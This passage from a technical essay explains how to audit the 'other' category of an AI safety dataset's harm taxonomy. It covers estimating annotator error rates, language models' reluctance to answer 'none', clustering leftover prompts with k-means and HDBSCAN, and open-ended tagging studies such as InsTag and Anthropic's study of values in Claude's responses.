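Sensitivity is an average, and it can differ greatly between kinds of item. Suppose 200 of the 714 unmapped prompts ask for copyrighted text and the other 514 ask for reckless financial advice. Requests for copyrighted text resemble none of the twelve categories, so annotators put 160 of them in "other". The financial prompts look like fraud, so annotators put only 54 of them in "other". Together these make up the 214.

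Copyright prompts outnumber financial ones by about three to one in the "other" category, even though the full dataset contains more than twice as many financial prompts as copyright prompts. An auditor who ranked candidate categories by their frequency in "other" would get the order wrong and might overlook financial advice altogether.

### Estimating the two error rates

Rereading the items in "other" shows how many of them belong there, but it can't show how many items annotators should have put there and instead placed under named categories. The auditor therefore needs a random sample from every category, including "other". Careful reviewers relabel this sample without seeing the original labels and decide whether any named category's definition covers each item.

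A simple random sample of 500 prompts would contain only about 36 unmapped ones. If 11 of those were originally in "other", the estimate of s would be 31%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 18% to 47%.

Sampling the bin separately makes better use of the reviewers' time. Suppose they relabel 200 of the 400 binned prompts and 800 of the 9,600 others, chosen at random across the named categories. They find 107 unmapped prompts in the first group and 42 in the second. Each count then has to be scaled up to the size of its group:

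- In "other": 107 ÷ 200 × 400 = 214 unmapped prompts.
- Under named categories: 42 ÷ 800 × 9,600 = 504 unmapped prompts.

The total is 718, so s is 214 ÷ 718, or about 30%. The bin also holds 186 of the dataset's 9,282 covered prompts, so f is about 2%. The 504 is uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 360 to 650.

The formula is useful for the next batch, since the auditor already has an estimate of p for this dataset. If the same annotators put 3% of 50,000 new prompts in "other", the unmapped share would be about 3.6%, assuming s and f stay the same. They may change if the new batch contains different kinds of unlisted prompts.

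Reviewers who know the twelve categories well may stretch the definitions just as the annotators did, which would make the estimate of p too low. The stretching would be easier to notice if reviewers wrote down which sentence of a definition covers each item.

### Counting votes

When several annotators label each item, the size of the bin also depends on how the auditor combines their labels. Suppose three annotators work independently, each with the error rates above. The auditor could place a prompt in "other" if at least two of them chose it, or if even one did.

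| Rule | Prompts in "other" | Of which unmapped |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three | 165 | 154 |
| At least one of three | 1,015 | 469 |

A majority vote for "other" produces a small set with few prompts that belong in existing categories, but it leaves out most of the unmapped prompts. An auditor looking for missing categories should read every item with even one vote for "other", although fewer than half of those would be unmapped. The real difference between the rules is likely to be smaller than in the table, because a prompt that looks like fraud to one annotator will probably look like fraud to the others. Ghosh and colleagues charted their unsafe items both ways, by the category most annotators chose and by every category at least one annotator chose.

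### When a language model does the labeling

Language models can be much worse than people at choosing "none". *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) measured this by removing the correct answer from three classification tasks. The tasks were answering four-choice questions about children's stories, sorting customer messages to a bank into 77 kinds of request, and choosing which of four equations belonged at a given point in a scientific paper. Because no correct label remained, the share of "none-of-them" answers directly measures s.

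The table gives the results for stories and banking when the researchers listed "none-of-them" among the options and when they mentioned it only in the instructions.

| | Stories, as an option | Stories, in the instructions | Banking, as an option | Banking, in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 80% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 | 50% | 62% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
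| Llama 3 | 43% | 4% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The banking task is the closest to an audit, since every item shares one long list of categories. In that task, the models almost always chose a wrong category over "none-of-them". This may be partly because the list of 77 requests contains similar ones, so removing one label often leaves another that almost fits. A detailed harm taxonomy also contains similar categories.

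An s of 1.8% would make the "other" bin useless. If the model also put 2% of covered items there, an unmapped item would be slightly less likely to end up in the bin than a covered one. The study doesn't report f, because the researchers offered "none-of-them" only when the correct label was missing.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found a similar problem with exam questions. When "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, most models failed to choose it, and even GPT-4o failed more than 31% of the time. Ordinary benchmark scores would not show this weakness. According to *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, only 352 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, include such an option.

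All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. An auditor can test a model by deleting a category from the taxonomy and asking the model to label items that belonged to it. The result gives a rough estimate of s, though items the original taxonomy leaves out may be harder to recognize than items from the deleted category.

### Opir's structured residual

A taxonomy can have a whole branch for leftover items instead of a single "other" label. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a family of small safety classifiers with a taxonomy of 996 labels on three levels. One of its 16 top-level categories is "other_or_uncertain", which contains 2 mid-level categories and 12 of the 854 lowest-level labels. The names of those 12 labels are in the files released with the models, not in the paper.

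Such a branch can automatically separate different kinds of leftover items, which a bare "other" category can't do. But the top-level label combines uncovered items with unclear ones, so auditors who use only the top level can't tell them apart.

The branch is also less open than free text. Stepanov and Smechov had language models write 30 unsafe prompts for each label in the taxonomy. If they did this for the whole residual branch, its 15 labels account for 450 prompts, all written to match existing descriptions. The classifier may learn to recognize those 15 categories but not an item that is unlike anything in the taxonomy. The published results are reported by benchmark, so they don't show how well the branch works.

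Opir can also leave items unlabeled, and these are easy to overlook. When it sorts items by type of harm, it scores each label separately and returns only those that score above a threshold, 0.5 by default, so some items get no label. An auditor should count these items along with those in "other_or_uncertain", since a harm that resembles nothing in the training data could produce low scores for every label.

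Users of Knowledgator's *Opir-multitask-large* supply the list of labels each time they run the model, so they can also leave out the residual category. In the model card, the sample list of top-level categories includes "other_or_uncertain", but the sample list for toxicity has six labels and no residual category. One limitation listed in the card is that the model can miss harms that the supplied labels don't represent.

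### When a smaller bin is a bad sign

Teams often revise their taxonomy or retrain their annotators between releases, and a smaller "other" category can look like progress. The table shows three changes that would each shrink the category in the invented dataset.

| Change | Unmapped prompts | Prompts in "other" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 400 |
| A new category covers 300 of the unmapped prompts | 414 | 316 |
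| Annotators wrongly bin 0.5% of covered prompts instead of 2% | 714 | 261 |
| Annotators recognize 10% of unmapped prompts instead of 30% | 714 | 257 |

Only the new category makes the taxonomy more complete, and it shrinks the "other" bin the least. Binning fewer prompts wrongly doesn't change what the taxonomy leaves out, but it makes the bin more useful, because 214 of its 261 prompts are now unmapped. The fall in sensitivity is harmful because it leaves only 71 unmapped prompts in the bin and puts the other 643 under named categories. An auditor couldn't distinguish these last two cases by bin size alone, since the bins hold 261 and 257 prompts.

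Sensitivity could fall for ordinary reasons. A manager might question annotators who use "other" often, or a new rule might require a written explanation for each use. Someone might broaden the definition of fraud until it includes most financial prompts, so that the taxonomy formally covers them but they are no easier to find. Quality checks can have mixed effects. In the Aegis project, leads re-evaluated at least 15% of the labels and sent corrections to the annotators. This should reduce careless use of "Other", but if the leads labeled a new kind of harm as criminal planning, their corrections would teach the annotators to do the same.

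Switching from human annotators to a language model is a particularly likely cause. If the model's sensitivity were as low as GPT-4's on the banking task and its false-other rate stayed at 2%, the bin would shrink from 400 prompts to about 199, and only 13 of them would be unmapped.

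## How can items that fit no category be grouped into new ones?

An auditor could read the 400 prompts in the invented dataset's "other" bin in an afternoon, but a dataset of a million prompts with the same residual rate would have 40,000 in that bin. With clustering, a program groups similar texts, and the auditor reads only a few from each group to see whether they share something the taxonomy lacks.

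### Which prompts to group

The bin is the easiest place to start because annotators have already filled it. However, most of the unmapped prompts are outside it, including 460 of the 514 that ask for reckless financial advice. To find more, the auditor can search the named categories for low-confidence labels, disagreement between annotators, and prompts unlike any category's examples.

If a classifier gives every category a probability, the entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the label is. Entropy is about 0.3 bits when fraud gets 95% and one other category gets 5%, 1 bit when fraud and harassment get 50% each, and 3.6 bits when all twelve categories are equally likely. A prompt with 3.6 bits probably fits nothing on the list. A prompt split between fraud and harassment may fit both, which is more a reason to clarify the boundary between them than to add a category. High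 entropy also won't reveal a financial prompt that fits no category if the classifier confidently labels it fraud.

*SciTopic* (2025), a method for finding topics in scientific papers, uses entropy to choose uncertain documents and asks a language model which of several candidates each one most resembles. If the model answers "Neither", the method drops the comparison. An auditor should keep the documents that get this answer, since they may fit no existing group.

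Disagreement between annotators reveals some of the prompts that a single annotator would mislabel. Suppose three annotators work independently, and each labels a financial prompt "other" 10.5% of the time (54 out of 514) and "fraud" the rest of the time. All three will choose "fraud" for 72% of these prompts, so disagreement flags only 28%, or fewer if the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Disagreement also flags prompts that are vague or fit two categories.

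The auditor can also measure how far each prompt's embedding lies from the nearest examples of every category. A request to copy out a novel is probably far from all of them, even if an annotator has labeled it fraud. A financial prompt is probably close to fraud, so this measure misses it too. The measure also flags prompts in a rare language or with odd formatting. Someone should check the examples by hand first, because 500 unmapped prompts already have named labels. If those serve as examples, other prompts of the same kind will appear to fit.

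Financial advice is hard to find with any of these methods, so the auditor still needs a random sample from the named categories, like the one used to estimate the annotators' error rates.

### From a pile of prompts to a candidate category

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the text to compare, either the whole prompt or a model's summary of one aspect, such as what the user wants to do with the answer.
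2. Turn each text into an embedding.
3. Run a clustering algorithm on the embeddings.
4. Give a person or a language model a few representative items from each cluster, usually those nearest its center, and ask for a name and a short definition.
5. Compare the definition with those in the taxonomy. A cluster named "fake bank emails" belongs under fraud, even though the word "fraud" doesn't appear in its name.
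6. Merge clusters that describe the same thing.

Finding good categories seems to be harder than sorting items into them. *ClusterFusion* (2025) separates the two tasks and reports that language models sort items almost as well as possible, while the quality of the proposed topics limits the result. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses one AI agent to propose categories from samples of the data, another to merge them, and another to check the merged list against previously unused texts. An audit could use the same check to test whether a candidate category describes more than the few items it was based on.

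Merging clusters can change the result more than the clustering does. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) studied 1,309 system prompts, the standing instructions developers give a chatbot. A clustering tool produced 240 concepts, which the researchers discussed and merged into seven topics. They had steered the tool with three broad questions drawn from their earlier reading of 41 prompts. That reading had also produced seven themes, so the clustering wasn't an independent check on it. An auditor who merges this heavily should keep the original list, because a broad topic such as "safety" could hide a new kind of harm.

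### K-means puts every item in a cluster

In k-means, the auditor first chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centers among the embeddings and assigns every item to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average position of its items and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum of the squared distances between items and their centers, but the result can depend on where the centers started.

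Every item ends up in a cluster, however poorly it fits, so k-means has the same weakness as forced choice. The choice of k also affects which kinds are visible. Auditors often choose it with the silhouette score, which compares an item's average distance to its own cluster (a) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b):

s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

A score near 1 means that the item sits well inside its cluster, and a negative score means that another cluster might suit it better.

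Averaging over all items gives large clusters more influence. In the bin of 400 prompts, a cluster of eight would contribute 2% of the average. Averaging within each cluster first gives every cluster the same weight, so with six clusters the eight prompts would contribute 17%. In *CART*, Semoglou, Tselentis and Pavlopoulos (2026) combined the two averages when they clustered Greek parliamentary debates to find those about a 2023 train crash. They also removed the quarter of paragraphs with the least certain cluster assignments, then clustered again. Removing these paragraphs makes sense for finding the main themes of a debate, but an auditor who did the same could discard many of the unmapped items.

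### HDBSCAN leaves some items out

HDBSCAN is a density-based algorithm, which means that it treats crowded regions as clusters and sparse regions as noise. The auditor sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. It measures the distance from each item to its m-th nearest neighbor, where m is a second setting. This distance is short in a crowded region and long in a sparse one.
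2. It links all the items into one network with the shortest links available, counting each link as at least as long as either item's distance from step 1.
3. It removes the links from longest to shortest, so that the network breaks into smaller and smaller groups.
4. It keeps the groups that hold together over a wide range of distances and labels the remaining items as noise.

*Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method* (2025), a study of students' physics essays, explains that breaking off a fragment smaller than the minimum cluster size doesn't count as a true split.

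The noise, meaning the items that HDBSCAN leaves without a cluster, can be a large part of the data. It was 32% of prompts in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), and 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents. The researchers in the 2026 study then moved every leftover item to the nearest topic, which brings back forced choice. In *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues excluded the leftover chatbot conversations from their main analysis to make the topics more coherent. An auditor should read the noise as a second "other" bin rather than reassign or exclude it.

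The number of clusters also depends on both settings, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found by trying 980 combinations of them on each of 12 topics. With a minimum size of 15 and the second setting at 1, the topics had between 6 and 17 clusters each. An auditor therefore can't use either algorithm to determine how many categories are missing.

### A kind with only eight prompts

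Suppose that 8 of the 54 financial prompts in the bin are actually requests for ways to pressure an elderly relative into changing a will, which none of the twelve definitions covers. The bin then holds 160 copyright prompts, 46 requests for reckless financial advice, these 8, and the 186 that belong elsewhere.

If the auditor runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15, the eight prompts can't form their own cluster, so no candidate category for them appears. HDBSCAN labels them as noise if they lie apart from the rest, or puts them in the financial cluster if they lie close to it. With a minimum of 5, they could form a cluster, but so could five misfiled phishing prompts that happen to have similar wording.

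A common rule of thumb for minimum cluster size wouldn't help. *PRISM-X* (2026) clusters conversations at two levels of detail. Each cluster must contain at least 1% of the items for broad topics or 0.5% for narrower ones, and never fewer than ten. For the 400 prompts in the bin, the minimum would be ten at both levels. For all 10,000 prompts, it would be 100 for broad topics and 50 for narrower ones.

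K-means has no minimum size, but it can miss the eight prompts too. Let d be the distance between the center of the eight and the center of the 46 financial prompts. Separating the two groups reduces the sum of squared distances by

(46 × 8 ÷ 54) × d² ≈ 6.8d²

Suppose the 160 copyright prompts consist of 80 requests for novels and 80 for song lyrics, with centers a distance e apart. Separating those reduces the sum by

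(80 × 80 ÷ 160) × e² = 40e²

The second reduction is larger whenever e is more than about 0.41d. If only one more cluster can be added, splitting novels from lyrics is better by this measure, even when those two groups are only half as far apart as the financial and will prompts.

The cluster's name would also hide the will prompts. The center of the combined 54 prompts lies only 15% of the way from the financial prompts to the will prompts, so the ten prompts nearest the center are probably all financial. Reading items from the edge of each cluster helps to find prompts like these. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* lists the five prompts furthest from each center as well as the five closest, although the model that named the clusters was given only the closest prompts and the most typical words.

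Zhao and Han (2025) point out in *Generalized Category Discovery under the Long-Tailed Distribution* that real data often has a few large categories and many small ones, while research on finding new categories has usually assumed evenly sized ones. To find small categories, an auditor can run HDBSCAN at several minimum cluster sizes and read the small clusters by hand. If the eight prompts about wills then became a thirteenth category, they would fall short of the threshold of 30, and the audit's coverage would drop from 100% to 92% (12 of 13 categories).

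### GLEAN and its 77% coverage

Researchers have tested category discovery most thoroughly by hiding some of the categories in datasets where all of them are known. *GLEAN* (Zou, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used three such datasets, none of them an alignment dataset: messages to a bank in 77 categories, requests to a digital assistant in 150, and programming questions in 20. Planted-gap tests also hide a known category, by removing it from the audit's own taxonomy.

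They picked between 5% and 50% of the categories at random as known and gave the method labels for a tenth of the items in each. All the other items were unlabeled and could belong to known or unknown categories. GLEAN then worked in rounds:

1. A small language model embedded every item, and k-means grouped the embeddings.
2. The method picked the 500 items with the highest entropy, based on their distances to the cluster centers.
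3. For each of these, GPT-4o mini chose the most similar item from five candidates drawn from nearby clusters.
4. GPT-4o mini wrote a name and description for every cluster from the ten items nearest its center, and then matched each uncertain item to one of the descriptions.
5. The method used these answers to retrain the embeddings, so that items judged similar moved closer together.

With a quarter of the bank categories known, accuracy rose during training from 47.5% to 74.6% on items from unknown categories and from 67.5% to 80.9% on items from known ones. The method relied on GPT-4o mini most for ambiguous messages, where the model was least reliable. It was right 56% of the time on the 300 most ambiguous bank messages, even after the researchers gave it examples and discarded its low-confidence answers, compared with 85% on random messages.

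Zou and colleagues also report that ten representatives per cluster gave 77% coverage and a semantic-match score of 71%. A program compared each generated name and description with all the true categories and matched it to the most similar one. Coverage here, unlike in an audit, means the share of true categories that received at least one match. The semantic-match score is the average similarity of the matched pairs, so it doesn't mean that 71% of the names were correct.

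The 77% coverage was measured with half of the categories already known, and it includes those known categories. Even if the method covered all of them, the rest of the coverage must come from unknown categories, which gives a lower limit on how many of those it found.

| Categories known | Coverage of all categories | Coverage of unknown categories, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 53% |
| 25% | 66% | 55% |
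| 50% | 77% | 54% |

The lower limit hardly changes. The apparent improvement from 58% to 77% could therefore come mostly from categories that the method already knew.

The semantic-match score is also a weak test of a name. With a tenth of the categories known, Zou and colleagues compared names based on the ten items nearest a cluster's center with names based on ten random items from the cluster. Coverage was 58% for the nearest items and 23% for the random ones, but the semantic-match scores were almost the same, at 70% and 67%. A vague name can resemble some true category fairly well while many other categories go unmatched.

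In one of their failures, GPT-4o mini gave the name "top_up_by_card" to a cluster of bank messages that included two about topping up an account by card and three about which cards the bank supports. The name describes the wording of the messages well but leaves out the category to which most of them belong.

Zou and colleagues also gave GLEAN the total number of categories, which nobody auditing a real dataset knows. When they tried HDBSCAN in place of k-means, accuracy on the bank data was almost the same (75.4% against 75.9%). But the smallest bank category had 32 training items, so this doesn't show how either algorithm handles a category with only eight items.

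*Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field's standard scoring method overstated accuracy on new categories by up to 25.63 points. The result concerns image classifiers with fixed outputs for known categories, so it may not apply to GLEAN's k-means clusters, which have no such outputs. An auditor comparing published methods should still check how the researchers matched clusters to categories.

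### Adding a topic only when none fits

Naming every cluster separately produces duplicates, such as "risky investments" and "bad financial tips". Brady and Islam (2025), in *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, avoided some of these duplicates by showing a model the topics found so far. They collected 8,047 political advertisements that ran on Facebook and Instagram in October 2024. After they removed near-duplicates, HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15 put 4,510 advertisements into 73 clusters.

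For each cluster in turn, a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, then read the five most typical advertisements and the current list of topics, and decided whether any topic fit. If none did, it wrote a new one. The list started empty and ended with 15 topics. In a second pass, the model assigned each cluster to one of these topics or to "other", which received two clusters.

The order in which the model processes the clusters can affect the list of topics. If "economy" is already on the list when the model reaches a cluster about property taxes, it may assign the cluster to that topic. If it reaches the property tax cluster first, it will add "property taxes" and probably add "economy" later. Brady and Islam followed HDBSCAN's arbitrary numbering of the clusters and left the effect of order for future work. Their finished list includes both "immigration" and "border security", but no cluster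 ended up under "border security". The model may have added that topic before "immigration" was available, then used the broader label in the second pass.

An auditor could test whether the topics depend on the order of the items by doing ten runs, shuffling the items each time. By the study's counts, one run needs about 160 short answers from the model, so ten would need only about 1,600. Topics that appear in most runs are better candidates for new categories than those that depend on a single order.

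There is little evidence that a shared list improves the labels. Two annotators each judged ten advertisements and chose the label written with the list as the best in 12 of 20 cases. But the average rating for this method was 2.8 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for labels the model wrote without seeing the list. The topics also didn't transfer well to advertisements outside the clusters. Brady and Islam labeled 200 of those by hand and tested four classifiers trained on the clustered ones, and the best classifier was right 60% of the time.

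To use the method in an audit, the auditor would start with the taxonomy's own definitions instead of an empty list. Each "no" would then point to a possible gap in the taxonomy. However, language models often choose a poor label over "none", as GPT-4 did with messages to a bank. A model that readily accepts "fraud" for the financial cluster would not propose a category for reckless advice. As with human reviewers, the auditor can ask the model to quote the part of the definition that applies.

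### When clusters follow the topic

The items in a cluster often share a subject or a style of wording, but the missing category may concern intent or harm. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are about phishing and half are about weapons, and on each subject, half come from people who want to cause harm and half from people who want to prevent it. Suppose also that changing a prompt's subject moves its embedding three times as far as changing its intent. K-means minimizes the total squared distance between embeddings and their cluster centers, and splitting the prompts by subject reduces that total nine times as much as splitting them by intent. With two clusters, k-means therefore separates phishing from weapons. It can recover all four groups if given four clusters, but the auditor may see two kinds of phishing prompt and two kinds of weapons prompt without noticing that intent divides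 both subjects.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They tried to group 1,000 solutions to school math problems by style of reasoning, using three kinds of embedding.

| Embedding | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Time and distance; money; counting objects |
| With an instruction to represent reasoning style | Time; money; counting objects |
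| Only features related to reasoning | Steps marked "first" and "then"; explanations with "so" and "since"; direct calculation |

Telling the embedding model which aspect mattered made almost no difference. The third approach used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, most with a written description, and kept the 500 whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning". The style groups were less clear-cut than some of the subject groups. Using only the group descriptions, a language model put 55% to 75% of solutions back in the right style group, compared with 42% to 98% for the subject groups.

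This approach has a drawback for safety data. Jiang and colleagues note that the company that supplied the autoencoder had removed many features related to harmful content. An auditor looking for a missing harm could therefore lack the features that describe it.

A simpler remedy is to have a language model summarize the relevant aspect of each prompt and embed the summary. Anthropic's Clio, which studies real conversations with Claude, also clusters summaries. In the second stage of *CART*, Semoglou and colleagues had a model reduce each relevant paragraph to a one-sentence claim about the train crash before clustering. Five annotators chose the model's claim as the best-fitting option in 84.6% of judgments, so a noticeable minority of the summaries may have been poor.

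In the invented dataset, this could separate reckless financial advice from fraud. The auditor would ask a model, without showing it the taxonomy, who a helpful answer could hurt and how. For a fraud prompt, the summary might be "another person loses money to the user". For a request to put a pension into a single stock, it might be "the user loses their own money". Both prompts mention money and returns, but the summaries differ on who loses the money. Summarizing everything labeled fraud, as well as the bin, could also find many of the 460 financial prompts that annotators put under named categories.

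The instructions should tell the model to leave the subject out of its summary of intent. A summary such as "wants to steal bank passwords" still contains the subject, so the clusters may follow it again. "Wants to deceive someone" works better. The model may also guess the intent from the subject and assume that anyone who mentions phishing intends to do it.

An auditor can test the summaries on a small set first. Suppose people label 300 prompts by intent, 100 each for causing harm, preventing it and teaching others. The auditor clusters the original prompts into three groups, then the summaries, and each time calculates the share of prompts that have their group's most common intent. Random groups would score slightly above a third. If the summaries don't score clearly higher than the original text, they aren't isolating intent.

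Even accurate summaries restrict the search to the aspect the auditor chose. *HERCULES* (2025) describes a clustering tool that can steer its summaries towards a theme, and warns that this steering can also influence how the higher-level clusters form. Summaries of who could be hurt would help find a missing harm, but they would leave out the prompt's language and the response's tone, so clustering them couldn't reveal a missing axis for either.

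## Can a model find missing categories without being given a list?

Clustering groups similar prompts, but someone still has to work out what each group has in common. A language model can instead read the prompts one at a time and describe each in its own words. The auditor then looks for descriptions that match nothing in the taxonomy. The results depend on what the auditor shows the model.

| Set-up | The model sees | It can find | Main weakness |
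|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tagging | Items, but no list | Any kind of item in the data | Thousands of overlapping tags |
| List plus additions | Items and the current list | Items that it judges not to fit the list | It tends to reuse listed categories |
| List-only review | The list, but no items | Kinds that the dataset may lack entirely | It has no items to check its ideas against |

In one request from the invented dataset, a user asks for encouragement to put a whole pension into one stock. In open-ended tagging, a model might tag this "retirement savings" and "risky investment". If it saw the twelve categories first, it might answer only "fraud". In a list-only review, it would probably suggest copyright, which other taxonomies include, but it might miss people who pressure an elderly relative into changing a will. Still, list-only review is the only one of these methods that can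 identify a harm missing from both the taxonomy and the data.

### InsTag and its four cleaning steps

In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built an early open-ended tagger for instruction data. They wanted to measure how varied public chatbot training datasets were and thought a fixed set of tags would be too inflexible. ChatGPT read each user query and wrote tags for the user's intentions, with a short explanation of each tag.

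The raw tags were full of duplicates, so the team cleaned them in four steps:

1. They dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541.
2. They removed differences in capitals, punctuation and word endings, so that "Information Retrieval" and "information_retrieval" became one tag. This left 7,157.
3. They clustered the tags' embeddings and merged those with similar meanings, such as "information request" and "request for more information". This left 6,587.
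4. They merged tags that almost always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

Lu and colleagues report over 100,000 raw tags in one passage and more than 12,000 in another, so it is unclear whether the filter in the first step removed more than 90% of the tags or closer to 30%.

The filter also runs before the steps that combine similar tags, so it can delete a category that is common overall. If ChatGPT labels 15 queries "copyright infringement", 12 "Copyright_Infringement" and 10 "copyright violation", the filter deletes all three tags, even though together they cover 37 queries, well above the threshold of 20. An auditor should merge tags before filtering them, if they filter at all.

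Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 2,000 tagged queries, and it found every tag correct in 96.1% of them. Three people reviewed a small sample and found no errors by majority vote. But these checks cover only the tags that ChatGPT wrote. A query about a pension with the single tag "financial planning" would pass, even though the tag leaves out the recklessness an auditor needs to know about.

Lu and colleagues defined a dataset's diversity as the share of all tags that appear in it. Because the tags come from many pooled datasets, this measure can reveal that one dataset lacks something another has, but not what they all lack.

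### What a frequency threshold removes

In *Diversity as a Reward*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) later used InsTag to select training data from 40,000 samples of common-sense questions, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 19,585 tags. To find the samples with the most tags, the team dropped tags that appeared fewer than five times, which left 1,948, about a tenth of the total. To select a varied set of samples, they set the minimum at one appearance, which kept every tag.

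An audit for missing categories resembles a search for variety. Somebody has probably already thought of the common kinds of request, so the rare tags deserve the most attention.

A model might tag four of the eight prompts about changing a relative's will "elder coercion", three "inheritance pressure" and one "undue influence". A threshold of 5 or 20 would delete all three tags. If the auditor merged them first, the combined tag would have eight prompts, enough to survive a threshold of 5 but not 20. A threshold of 1 would keep all three tags, but the auditor might have thousands of other rare tags to read. The auditor could have a model pick out the rare tags that suggest someone could get hurt, and read those first.

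### How Anthropic extracted 3,307 values

Huang and colleagues used open-ended tagging on a much larger scale to find the values in Claude's responses. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and had a model keep the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and named the values in the assistant's messages, using one to four words for each. The researchers instructed it to look for places where the assistant supported the user's values, raised considerations of its own or redirected a request. They didn't give it a list of values.

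The team embedded the 3,307 values and grouped them with k-means. A language model proposed names for the groups, removed duplicates, assigned each value to a group and then rewrote the names to fit the contents. Repeating this produced 266 groups, then 26, then 5. The team reviewed every group and corrected unclear or inaccurate names.

| Top-level group | Share of all value expressions |
|---|---|
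| Practical | 31.4% |
| Epistemic (about knowledge and reasoning) | 22.2% |
| Social | 21.4% |
| Protective | 13.9% |
| Personal | 11.1% |

The number five is not a finding, because Huang and colleagues chose it in advance, along with the number of levels.

The broad groups also hide the most worrying results. All five descriptions are about things worth having, such as safety or personal growth, so they give no hint that the values underneath include "dominance" and "amorality". Value Imprint's seven categories had the same weakness, but here the lower levels preserve the information. Most of the undesirable values appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 of the 308,210. At that rate, a dataset of 10,000 items would contain about one example, which any minimum count above 1 would remove. The study also omits the rarest values, because its privacy rules removed any that appeared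 in only one or a few conversations.

Six people checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged the values extracted for the assistant correct in 79 of them (98.8%). This check was broader than InsTag's because the reviewers also considered which values they would have named and whether the model had covered them. However, the team did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. Claude was also labeling responses from its own company's models, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its training may predispose it to see helpfulness, which was the most common value, found in 23.4% of conversations.

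### How a list anchors the answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) measured it with four policy experts who were looking for topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two experts received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, along with its labels for each paragraph, and the other two worked without help.

The unaided pair found 14 and 21 topics and combined them into a list of 27. The pair with GPT-4's list found 14 and 12 and ended with 12, mostly by grouping or removing the model's suggestions. Part of the difference arose when each pair combined its topics. The aided experts shared six topics, so they had 20 different ones before they cut the list to 12. With only two people in each group, individual habits could also explain some of the gap.

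All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of them:

- civil society advocacy
- transportation
- policy institutions
- policing and surveillance
- academia

Choi and colleagues describe the missed topics as having low prevalence. That fits four of them, which each had 6% coverage or less in the first set of interviews, but civil society advocacy had 16.4%, so a model can evidently miss a fairly common topic too.

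In a second stage, the experts applied the final list to four new interviews, sometimes with GPT-4's labels visible. Their agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) averaged 0.44 without the labels and 0.72 with them. One expert's agreement rose by only 3 points and another's by 55, though each expert labeled different interviews in the two conditions. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the labels, so a busy audit team would be reluctant to stop using them.

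There is less evidence that lists anchor models in the same way. In *SCALE* (2025), model agents revised codebooks for social-science texts. They added useful details and examples but kept rigidly to the existing categories, whereas human experts could add or drop categories when necessary. This resembles a list-only review, although the agents also worked with texts.

Some instructions deliberately anchor the model more strongly to existing codes. The prompt in *Thematic Analysis with Open-Source Generative AI and Machine Learning* (2024) tells the model to propose a new code only after trying hard to describe the text with the codes it already has, alone or combined. This prevents duplicates, but it also lets a model describe the prompts about wills as harassment plus fraud and conclude that nothing is missing. In *LOGOS* (2025), the model also prioritizes existing codes but marks any new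 one with "NEW:", so an auditor can at least collect and read the additions.

An auditor can measure the effect by giving the same model the 149 unmapped prompts that reviewers found in the invented dataset twice, with and without the twelve categories. Suppose its free tags identify the missing kind in 120 prompts, but with the list it proposes a new category for only 45. The list has then made the model miss 75 prompts that it could otherwise recognize. The auditor should also include some covered prompts to see how often the model proposes an unnecessary category.

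Having the model write its tags before it sees the taxonomy avoids some of this problem. In a separate request, the model then checks each tag against the taxonomy's definitions. It may still stretch a definition to fit a tag, but the auditor can see this from the original tag.

### Six models and 930 labels

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, had six models independently sort posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum. These posts are not an alignment dataset, but people take similar problems to chatbots. Each model worked through the posts with a growing list of topics, much like the one Brady and Islam used. Although the study let the categories emerge from the posts, a model's early topics could therefore anchor its later ones.

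The models produced 930 raw labels, and Claude Sonnet 4 merged those with similar meanings into 70 categories. Two standard topic-modeling methods had found only two broad clusters in the same material. Van Nuenen's explanation is that people tell different stories about infidelity and controlling behavior but use much the same words.

Four models then applied the 70 categories to 11,565 posts, and all four chose the same main topic for only 17.8% of them. This figure measures how consistently the four models applied the merged list, not how many topics the six models had discovered in common.

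One post came from a 19-year-old woman with severe anxiety about large groups, whose boyfriend insisted that they spend every weekend with his family. One model labeled it a boundary violation. The other models' labels were unequal effort, a family's disapproval of a partner, and family conflict. Van Nuenen found that their disagreements were often about whether to describe a situation as harmful or neutral, and treats these disagreements as evidence that the categories are contested.

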